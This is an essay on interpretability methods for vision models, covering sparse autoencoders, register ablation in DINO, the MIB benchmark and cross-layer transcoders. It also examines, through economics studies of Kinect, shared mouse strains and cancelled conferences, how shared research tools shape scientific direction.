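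The preference for CLIP is older than the shared weights. Fry and Rao's group chose it when there were no vision SAEs to download. Later groups that trained everything themselves made similar choices, including Kim and colleagues and, in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues. Independently of Prisma, CLIP is attractive because its text encoder helps researchers label what they find and because many larger systems contain it.

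DINO is a better test of whether public SAEs determined which models people studied. Prisma's SAEs are for the original 2021 model, but Kim and colleagues used its successor, DINOv2. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, and said they chose it because people use it for many tasks, including segmentation, object tracking and robotics. They trained a new SAE even though the Ohio State SAE for DINOv2 was already public. The model's popularity explains these choices better than the availability of SAE weights does.

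*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that tools influenced which models researchers studied. It used Overcomplete, which accepts activations from any network, and covered a wider range of models than Prisma supported: a standard vision transformer, DINOv2, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet50. But Fel wrote Overcomplete himself, and he may have made it general because he wanted to compare different kinds of network.

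The SAEs for all five of those models were trained on ImageNet, as were Prisma's. ImageNet was the standard dataset long before either library existed, so the tools didn't create this habit, but they can spread its effects. For example, people also use DINOv2 on satellite images and medical scans. An SAE trained on ImageNet photographs is unlikely to have good latents for crop fields or tumours, even if DINOv2 represents them well. Anyone who downloads the SAE inherits that gap, including people who would have chosen different training images for their own question.

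The questions at the workshops have remained varied. CVPR's collection for HOW lists papers on how vision transformers group the parts of an object, detecting a model's mistakes from its logits at successive layers, and concepts in diffusion transformers. CVF's *The 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2026) lists papers on deepfake detectors and protecting images from use in training.

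### What to put in place of a removed token

A default setting, such as replacing a removed token with zeros, can affect results without researchers noticing that they made a choice. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) tested how misleading this default can be.

Researchers studied registers, extra tokens that give a vision transformer a place to keep information about the whole image. Large vision transformers trained without labels otherwise tend to store this information in patches that show little of interest, such as empty sky, which makes those patches less useful for tasks that depend on location. Developers can avoid this problem by adding a few registers.

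Parodi and colleagues tested DINOv2 and DINOv3, each with four registers. After every block, they replaced the register vectors with zeros, each layer's average over 5,000 ImageNet images, random noise with the same mean and variance, or the registers from other images in the same batch. They then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the image's class from the CLS token, and how well another could label each patch. The table gives results for the small versions of the models. The segmentation score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

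| Registers replaced with | DINOv2 classification | DINOv3 classification | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv3 segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 67.3% | 62.0% | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% | 61.7% | 47.6% |
| Averages | 67.0% | 62.1% | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| Matched noise | 67.0% | 62.0% | 71.5% | 78.6% |
| Other images' registers | 67.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 78.6% |

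DINOv3's accuracy was the same when its registers came from a different image. On these tasks, the model needs plausible vectors in the register positions, but it hardly matters which image they come from. A researcher who had only replaced the registers with zeros would have concluded instead that they hold information the model needs to recognise an image. In DINOv3's last layer, the CLS token gives 29 per cent of its attention to the registers, so unfamiliar vectors such as zeros disturb much of what it receives. Parodi and colleagues found the same pattern in the base-size models.

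Two of their supporting arguments are weaker. They contrast the registers with the CLS token, where even substituting an average reduces classification accuracy to chance (0.1 per cent). But the classifier reads the CLS token, so it then gets the same vector for every image and could not do better. They also argue that registers protect the patches from damage to the CLS token, because zeroing that token lowered segmentation by 37.1 points in DINOv2 without registers and by less than one point with them. This may be right, but the figures come from zero-ablation, the method they warn against, so the true effect could be smaller.

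According to Parodi and colleagues, earlier studies of registers replaced tokens with zeros without checking a more realistic replacement. This practice is not clearly due to Prisma, since researchers can zero a token in one line of ordinary PyTorch, and Parodi and colleagues used ordinary PyTorch hooks for their own experiments. Their main result still matters for toolkits because Prisma's users supply the replacement value themselves, and the easiest one to write is likely to become the usual choice.

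Parodi and colleagues recommend replacing registers with averages or with other images' registers, as well as with zeros. They found that averages over 100 images worked as well as averages over 5,000. For four registers at 12 layers of a base-size model, the averages come to 12 × 4 × 768 = 36,864 numbers, or about 150 kilobytes. Library developers could ship them with each supported model, which would make the better option almost as easy as using zeros alone.

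Averages are not the best choice for every experiment, though. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods on language models, compared them with values from a matched second input. In one test, which used a standard search method to find the circuit in GPT-2 that completes a sentence with the right name, the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the whole model's was 0.29 with averages and 0.03 with matched inputs, where zero is best. The scoring also used matched inputs, which gave matched inputs an advantage. Averages did slightly better in a model whose circuit the researchers knew in advance.

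### Whether latents are better than neurons

The vision toolkit relies heavily on SAEs, which research on language models has given reasons to doubt. The other half of MIB tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds one piece of information. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 and has to carry a one. The researcher takes the features that supposedly hold the carried digit and gives them the values they have when the model adds 30 and 47, which needs no carrying. If the features are the right ones, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

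Mueller and colleagues tried this with neurons (here, the individual numbers in an activation) and SAE latents, training a mask for both to select the units to swap. They also tested distributed alignment search, which learns new directions for each piece of information from examples of how the answer should change. The table gives the percentage of correct changes in Google's Gemma 2 model, averaged over layers and test sets.

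| Information to find | Alignment search | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a science quiz | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Letter of the right answer | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Carried digit in a sum | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

SAE latents did no better than neurons overall and clearly worse on the quiz. No method found the carried digit in Gemma 2, which may not represent it in this form. Mueller and colleagues noted that SAEs had also done poorly against simple methods in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models. The team used published SAEs and did not tune every method exhaustively, so a better SAE might narrow the gap.

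*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) had reported a related problem in models trained on artificial languages, where SAEs found meaningful features but changing those features did not have the intended effects. A modified training objective that used the structure of the data produced features with more predictable effects. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported that non-linear methods were substantially better at finding particular pieces of information in a later competition on MIB. An ordinary SAE represents each concept as a direction, so the result is some evidence that its form is too simple for certain concepts.

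These results don't transfer directly to images, and the evidence from vision is mixed. Kim and colleagues preserved much more of a vision transformer's class score with selected latents than with selected neurons, but Joseph's steering study found similar shares of steerable units among latents and neurons. The tests also measure different things, since a set of latents can preserve most of a score even if none of them isolates the one property a researcher wants to change.

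MIB also suggests how a toolkit could narrow research methods. Alignment search did better than SAEs on the benchmark, but it is harder to share. A developer can train one SAE and publish it for everybody, while alignment search has to learn new directions for every piece of information. It also needs pairs of inputs with known answers, which are hard to make with photographs. Researchers who start from a downloaded SAE may ask which latents respond to a dog and never test whether the model represents the dog's position separately from its breed.

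In 2024, while she was building Prisma, Joseph warned that the images that activate a neuron most may not show what it does. Her example was a CLIP neuron for politics that she said represented either Trump or LGBTQ values, depending on how active it was. She called responding to different things at different strengths mixed selectivity. This differs from superposition, in which features share neurons. A researcher who compares only the top images might find the SAE's latents cleaner than the neurons and conclude that the SAE had undone superposition, when it may only have separated strong responses from weak ones. Joseph questioned whether superposition was a valid model at all, and suggested describing images from the whole range of a unit's activation.

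### Dictionaries that agree between training runs

Vision researchers have also improved SAEs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues started from the problem that two training runs can give different dictionaries. They trained the same SAE on the same DINOv2 activations several times, changing only the random starting point. They then matched each direction in one dictionary with a direction in another to maximize the average similarity. On a scale where 1 means identical, top-K SAEs scored 0.54.

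Published weights can hide this instability. If research groups that downloaded the same file agree about a latent, their agreement is evidence about the file but only weak evidence about the vision model.

The archetypal SAE restricts where the dictionary's directions can point. An ordinary SAE can place them anywhere, including where no real activation lies. Fel and colleagues first grouped the activations from ImageNet into 32,000 clusters and took the center of each. The dictionary is then

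D = W C + Λ,

where each row of C is a cluster center and each row of W contains weights that are zero or more and add up to one. Every direction is thus a weighted average of typical activations, plus a small correction Λ. With the correction, stability rose to 0.93, while explained variance stayed almost the same (89.3 per cent, compared with 89.5 for top-K).

The researchers also made collages from known objects, such as different gems, and checked whether single latents indicated which objects were present. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81 per cent with top-K to 94 per cent. The test is useful because they knew what was in each picture. It shows that the latents track the objects, but not that the model uses those latents, which MIB would require.

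Some of the gain in stability may come from the design of the test. In the published sample code, every direction starts at a cluster center, so runs that share the centers start from the same dictionary. The archetypal dictionary's stable rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of its size, was about 6, compared with 142 for top-K. Two dictionaries concentrated in so few directions are also easier to match. A stable dictionary is still more useful to share, but the stability score alone doesn't prove that it found the model's real concepts.

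Fel and colleagues used this kind of SAE to study DINOv2. It had 32,000 latents and explained over 88 per cent of the variance. About eight latents were active per token, compared with hundreds in Prisma's SAEs for CLIP. The researchers published the dictionary as an interactive website. To find out which latents matter for a task, they trained a linear readout for it and multiplied each latent's average activation by its weight in the readout.

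Different tasks used different latents. Segmentation relied on latents for object borders, and depth estimation relied on latents for three families of visual cues. For classification, some important latents were active everywhere except on the object. This illustrates Joseph's concern, since someone who looked only at the patches that activate such a latent would see background and might miss its connection to the object.

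The researchers also question the theory behind SAEs, which treats an activation as a sum of a few nearly orthogonal directions. Within one image, DINOv2's tokens form a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers remove positional information. They propose that a token combines several mixtures, such as one that places it near "rabbit" among animals and another near "brown" among colours. Attention already works in a similar way, because each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors and the model adds the heads' outputs together. On this view, a concept is a limited region, and making a latent extremely strong may push the activation out of it.

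Fel and colleagues, including Joseph, present this as a hypothesis. Part of their evidence is that directions in the dictionary resemble one another more than the standard theory predicts. But in the earlier study, archetypal SAEs produced directions more similar to one another than ordinary SAEs did, so the method may have caused some of the similarity. The pattern among the tokens is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the dictionary.

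### Transcoders across layers

Unlike an SAE, a transcoder imitates a layer's computation, in this case by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active features. Chatzoudis and colleagues adapted a version from language research in which the features of one layer also help to predict the outputs of later layers. The prediction for layer j is

ŷ(j) = Σ z(i) · W(i→j), taken over all layers i up to and including j,

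where z(i) contains the features active at layer i and W(i→j) is a learned table that converts them into a contribution to layer j. A researcher can therefore see how much each earlier layer contributes to the prediction.

The researchers replaced CLIP's real MLP outputs with the predictions and measured accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories. The original CLIP-B/32 scored 80.42 per cent.

| MLPs replaced | Tokens affected | Separate transcoder per layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
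|---|---|---|---|
| Last five | All | 80.02% | 80.44% |
| All twelve | CLS only | 80.46% | 80.86% |
| All twelve | All | 70.10% | 68.90% |

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders works well in late layers, but small errors build up when the replacement covers every layer and patch. The good result for the CLS token alone is weaker evidence, because the patches still pass through the original MLPs. In a larger CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues had replaced the MLPs' direct contributions with averages and lost only about one point of accuracy. Comparing the transcoders with averages would show how much of the accuracy is due to the transcoders.

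Chatzoudis and colleagues also tested whether the contributions identify the layers that matter. They changed only the prediction for the last MLP. Removing the highest-scoring layer lowered accuracy on the ImageNet categories from 80.54 to 74.94 per cent, while keeping only the top four layers gave 80.56 per cent. The results were less clear on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, where removing the top layer gave 59.68 per cent and keeping the top four gave 59.96 per cent.

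The cross-layer version leaves out the attention layers, so it can't show how information moves between patches. It also takes a lot of compute to train. Twelve layers need 78 decoder matrices, and with 12,288 features per layer these contain about 736 million weights, more than eight times as many as CLIP-B/32's own blocks. Few groups are likely to train one for every model they want to study, so a good published one for CLIP-B/32 would save other researchers much more work than a published SAE does, and give them a stronger reason to choose that model.

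## What other sciences show about tools and research direction

Vision interpretability can't show how much tools change research, because it is one small field and no comparison group of laboratories was denied Prisma. Economists have found better tests in other sciences, using cases where an accident, a legal agreement or a random draw gave some researchers a tool or a meeting that similar researchers did not get.

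Many of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. The economists measure how much output changed in the group that had the tool, subtract the change in the comparison group over the same years, and attribute the remainder to the tool. They have to assume that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

### A cheap motion sensor

Kinect is a motion sensor that Microsoft launched on 4 November 2010 as an accessory for its Xbox games console. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, studied its effect on computer science and electrical engineering. Before Kinect, some researchers who wanted to track movement in three dimensions wrote algorithms to work out depth from ordinary cameras. Others bought depth cameras for $10,000 to $20,000 and still had to write code to clean up the images. Kinect cost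 $150 and did much of this work itself.

An electronics company offered a prize for software that would connect the sensor to an ordinary computer, and a Spanish undergraduate won it within a week. Microsoft opposed the hackers at first and only later accepted their work, so researchers could hardly have planned for the new tool.

Furman and Teodoridis compared papers from the four years before the launch with those from the four years after. They identified 12,549 researchers who had already published on motion sensing and 9,590 who first did so after the launch. They compared each group with other researchers who had similar records of publications, co-authors and topics. To measure the range of researchers' work, they used a program that sorted abstracts into about 50 topics based on which words tend to occur together.

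The newcomers' average output rose from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while the comparison group's fell from 1.09 to 1.02. The method subtracts the second change from the first, which gives 0.61 + 0.07 = 0.68 papers a year, or 64 per cent of the newcomers' earlier output. The full statistical model gives 65 per cent.

| Change relative to similar researchers | Already in motion sensing | New to motion sensing | Newcomers' other papers only |
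|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics per year | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| Shift to new topics from one year to the next | +7% | +66% | +22% |

Going by these figures, the tool widened the range of topics people studied. One newcomer, who had worked on sound waves, started using sound and video together to detect seizures in infants.

The newcomers' figures are probably too high, though. Furman and Teodoridis counted people as newcomers only if they later published on motion sensing, so everyone in the group had taken up a new topic after the launch. A researcher who won a large grant in 2011 and hired three students would be more likely to join this group and also to publish more on everything else, so leaving out the motion-sensing papers doesn't solve the problem. The figures for established researchers, which show much smaller gains, are safer because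 those people qualified through work they did before the launch.

Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of automation from that of the low price or the publicity. They doubt that price explains everything, because well-funded universities were among the institutions whose output of highly cited papers grew most.

If a vision library affected research the way Kinect did, it would make established researchers slightly more productive and let outsiders try the subject. It would also spread researchers over more questions, despite the worry that they would all study CLIP-B/32. But Kinect can record almost any indoor scene, while an SAE fits one model at one point in its computation, so these effects are more plausible for a library of hooks than for a set of published weights.

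### Mice and cell cultures

Engineered mice are a better comparison for published weights, because one laboratory makes each strain and others may want to use it. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made it cheaper for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked engineered mice to the papers that described them, then compared later research on the mice covered by the agreements with later research on other engineered mice.

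Research using the newly accessible mice increased, mainly because scientists explored a wider range of questions. According to the abstract of the published version, new researchers also entered the area, and the agreements did not reduce the creation of new mice. The last finding is reassuring because laboratories might have made fewer new mice if they had to share them on easy terms. Furman and Teodoridis estimate that research citing the mice increased by 22 to 43 per cent.

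Furman and Stern (2007), in *A Penny for your Quotes*, studied biological resource centres, which store cell cultures and other living materials and supply them to laboratories. They argued that researchers without affordable access to these materials must "reinvent" the wheel. The centres' effect is difficult to measure because scientists tend to deposit materials that already look important, and papers about such materials would attract more citations anyway. Furman and Stern therefore chose materials that reached a centre some time after the original paper and compared citations before and after the deposit. According to Furman and Teodoridis, the later published study found that research referring to the materials rose by 50 to 125 per cent.

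Both studies count research that refers to a particular mouse or culture. If a laboratory switches from an unshared strain to a shared one, the count rises even though the laboratory does no more research. The count is therefore a doubtful measure of productivity but a reasonable measure of research direction, since the laboratory has changed what it works on.

Sharing could therefore concentrate research on a few materials and still widen the range of questions asked about them. In vision interpretability, many papers would then study CLIP-B/32 but ask different questions about it. A test would need to count how often researchers used each model file before and after Prisma released its SAEs, and measure how much their questions varied.

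### Meetings that some researchers missed

The American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August 2012, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, could identify the people who had lost their chance to meet. They looked for papers that these people later wrote together, and did the same for the meetings of 2009 to 2011. For comparison, they used the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, which took place as usual in April 2012. The study covered 17,467 academics.

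Cancelling the conference lowered the chance that a participant would later write a paper with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16 per cent. The fall was clear only for co-authors at different institutions, which makes sense because colleagues in the same department don't need a conference to meet. Campos and colleagues detected no change in the total number of papers people published. People who missed the meeting may have found other co-authors, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

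Collaborations between people with papers on the same theme fell by about half. This result was weaker, and no longer statistically clear, among people who were almost certain to have attended. If it holds, the meeting mainly connected people who already worked on similar subjects. A workshop like this could strengthen a specialty without drawing many people into it.

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School who were interested in a grant programme to 90-minute sessions for sharing information about their work. Being in the same session raised the chance that two researchers would apply for a grant together from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent, an increase of 75 per cent. The effect was larger for people in the same specialisation.

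Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the publications of scientists in the same experiment for six years. The scientists had worn badges that recorded their face-to-face interactions. The researchers counted joint papers and also checked whether scientists' later papers used subject keywords from the work of people they had met, which comes closer to measuring research direction. Talking doubled this transfer of keywords between scientists with moderately similar interests, but had little effect when their interests were very similar or very different.

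Pairs with some common interests also wrote 1.2 more papers together, while pairs from the same field wrote about one fewer. These effects are surprisingly large for one symposium, so they need to be replicated elsewhere. They suggest that a vision workshop would change people's research most by introducing, say, a specialist in language-model circuits to someone who studies image generators. Two people who already train SAEs on CLIP would have less to learn from each other. This is an argument for HOW's wider call for papers, as long as the people it attracts still have something in common.

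Cheaper travel also seems to affect which projects scientists choose. According to *How do travel costs shape collaboration*, after travel costs fell, chemists took on more novel projects and more projects that combined skills from different subfields or relied on specialised equipment.

Suppose, for illustration, that a small workshop has 100 attendees, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. For pairs on the same theme, Campos and colleagues estimated a loss of about 1.6 collaborations per 10,000 pairs, which would be 0.8 for the whole workshop. Boudreau and colleagues found an increase of 12 joint grant applications per 10,000 pairs, which would be about six for the workshop, but only if every pair had spent a 90-minute session together. Nobody could detect effects this small by comparing the numbers of papers at MIV and HOW.

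A list of projects that began at a workshop would not be enough either. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* (2023) tested five-day workshops for early-career medical researchers. The participants formed 12 new teams, seven of which received pilot funding from the organisers, and most participants thought the event would help their work. The comparison with a control group, however, gave only modest evidence of a benefit. Participants reported more grants than the control group, but only in one version of the analysis, and more people had dropped out of the control group, which may have made that group look worse than it was.

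### Why researchers take up a tool

The sociologist Joan Fujimura offered an explanation for why some tools spread and others don't. In her work on cancer research, she described "standardized packages", which combine a theory with techniques for investigating it. Her main example was the theory that cancer can begin with changes in certain normal genes. This theory spread together with standard methods for copying and altering DNA. A laboratory that adopted the package got an important question and a set of experiments it could finish.

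In vision interpretability, the package would be the theory of superposition together with SAEs. Fujimura's account predicts that laboratories with different backgrounds will adopt the package and apply it to their own problems, as groups have done by training SAEs for radiology reports, wildlife photographs and image generators. The account also explains why Rao's group and Kim and colleagues could use the method without Prisma's weights, since a package doesn't depend on any one supplier.

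Some researchers, though, seem to want to use SAEs whether or not they accept the theory behind them. Joseph questioned superposition while she was building Prisma, and Fel and colleagues used an SAE to argue against part of that theory.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Deep neural networks, for example, became practical on a large scale only when researchers could train them on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games.

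Hooker's account predicts that vision researchers will prefer methods that existing tools make easy. SAEs should then spread faster than distributed alignment search, which did better in tests on language models but is harder to share. The popularity of SAEs fits this prediction, but alignment search also needs matched pairs of images, which a better library would not supply. The account also predicts that researchers will prefer vision transformers to convolutional networks, because code written for language models is easier to adapt to them. That preference would be only weak evidence for the account, since vision transformers were already popular for other reasons.

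If someone released excellent software for alignment search on images and included matched pictures, Hooker's theory implies that many researchers would switch to it. Fujimura's implies that they would switch only if it helped with a question they already cared about or came with a new one they found attractive.

Lucid fits neither theory well. Olah's team had good software and an ambitious theory, yet its leading members moved to language models. Hooker's theory can at least explain why few newcomers took up Lucid later, when it depended on outdated software.

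### How hard each tool is to replace

A tool should change research more if people would struggle to manage without it. The tools in these studies differ enormously in this respect.

| Tool | What a researcher without it would have to do |
|---|---|
| A hook on one attention head | Write a few lines of PyTorch |
| An SAE for one layer | Find good settings, then train for roughly 5 to 14 hours |
| SAEs for 11 layers in each of three models | Train for roughly 400 to 460 hours |
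| Kinect | Buy a camera for $10,000 to $20,000 and write software for it |
| An engineered mouse | Alter the animal's genes and breed from it, if the law allows |
| CLIP itself | Collect a huge set of captioned images and train a large model on them |

A competent programmer can write a hook in an afternoon, much faster than a laboratory can breed a mouse, so the large effects found for mice and cell cultures are a poor guide to the effect hooks alone could have. Prisma's tutorials and consistent names would take longer to replace, but there is no good estimate of how much time they save.

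SAE weights cost more to replace than hooks, but still not much. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for a graphics card, each of Kim and colleagues' SAEs would cost $24 to $28 to train, and the whole set $800 to $920. The time they spent finding good settings may have been worth more than that. If cost were all that mattered, published SAEs should have a larger effect than hooks but a much smaller one than the mice.

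An SAE resembles a mouse strain more closely when someone wants to check an earlier result. Latents differ between training runs, so a researcher checking a claim about one of them needs the original file, just as a biologist repeating an experiment may need the original strain. *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* describes access to identical strains as one benefit of shared collections. If the comparison holds, published SAEs should be most useful for follow-up work on particular latents and less useful to groups like Kim's, which needed SAEs for different models and layers.

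Microsoft made Kinect for video game players, so the timing of its release did not depend on what computer scientists wanted to study. Prisma's developers built their library because they wanted to study vision models. A rise in papers after Prisma's release would therefore partly reflect the interest that had led people to build it, even if Prisma had the same effect as Kinect. Many more potential users had also heard of Kinect, since Microsoft sold more than eight million in two months.

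The mice may be most like the vision models. Few university labs could have trained the original CLIP, and OpenAI decided whether outsiders could have its weights. Once OpenAI published them, anyone could attach hooks or train an SAE. If the results on mice carry over, public model weights should lead to more research and a wider range of questions. That would help explain why researchers kept working on CLIP and DINO when they could not look inside Gemini or Sora. A good test would be a model whose owner kept it closed for years, then released the weights for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Researchers could compare work on it before and after the release with work on similar models that stayed closed.
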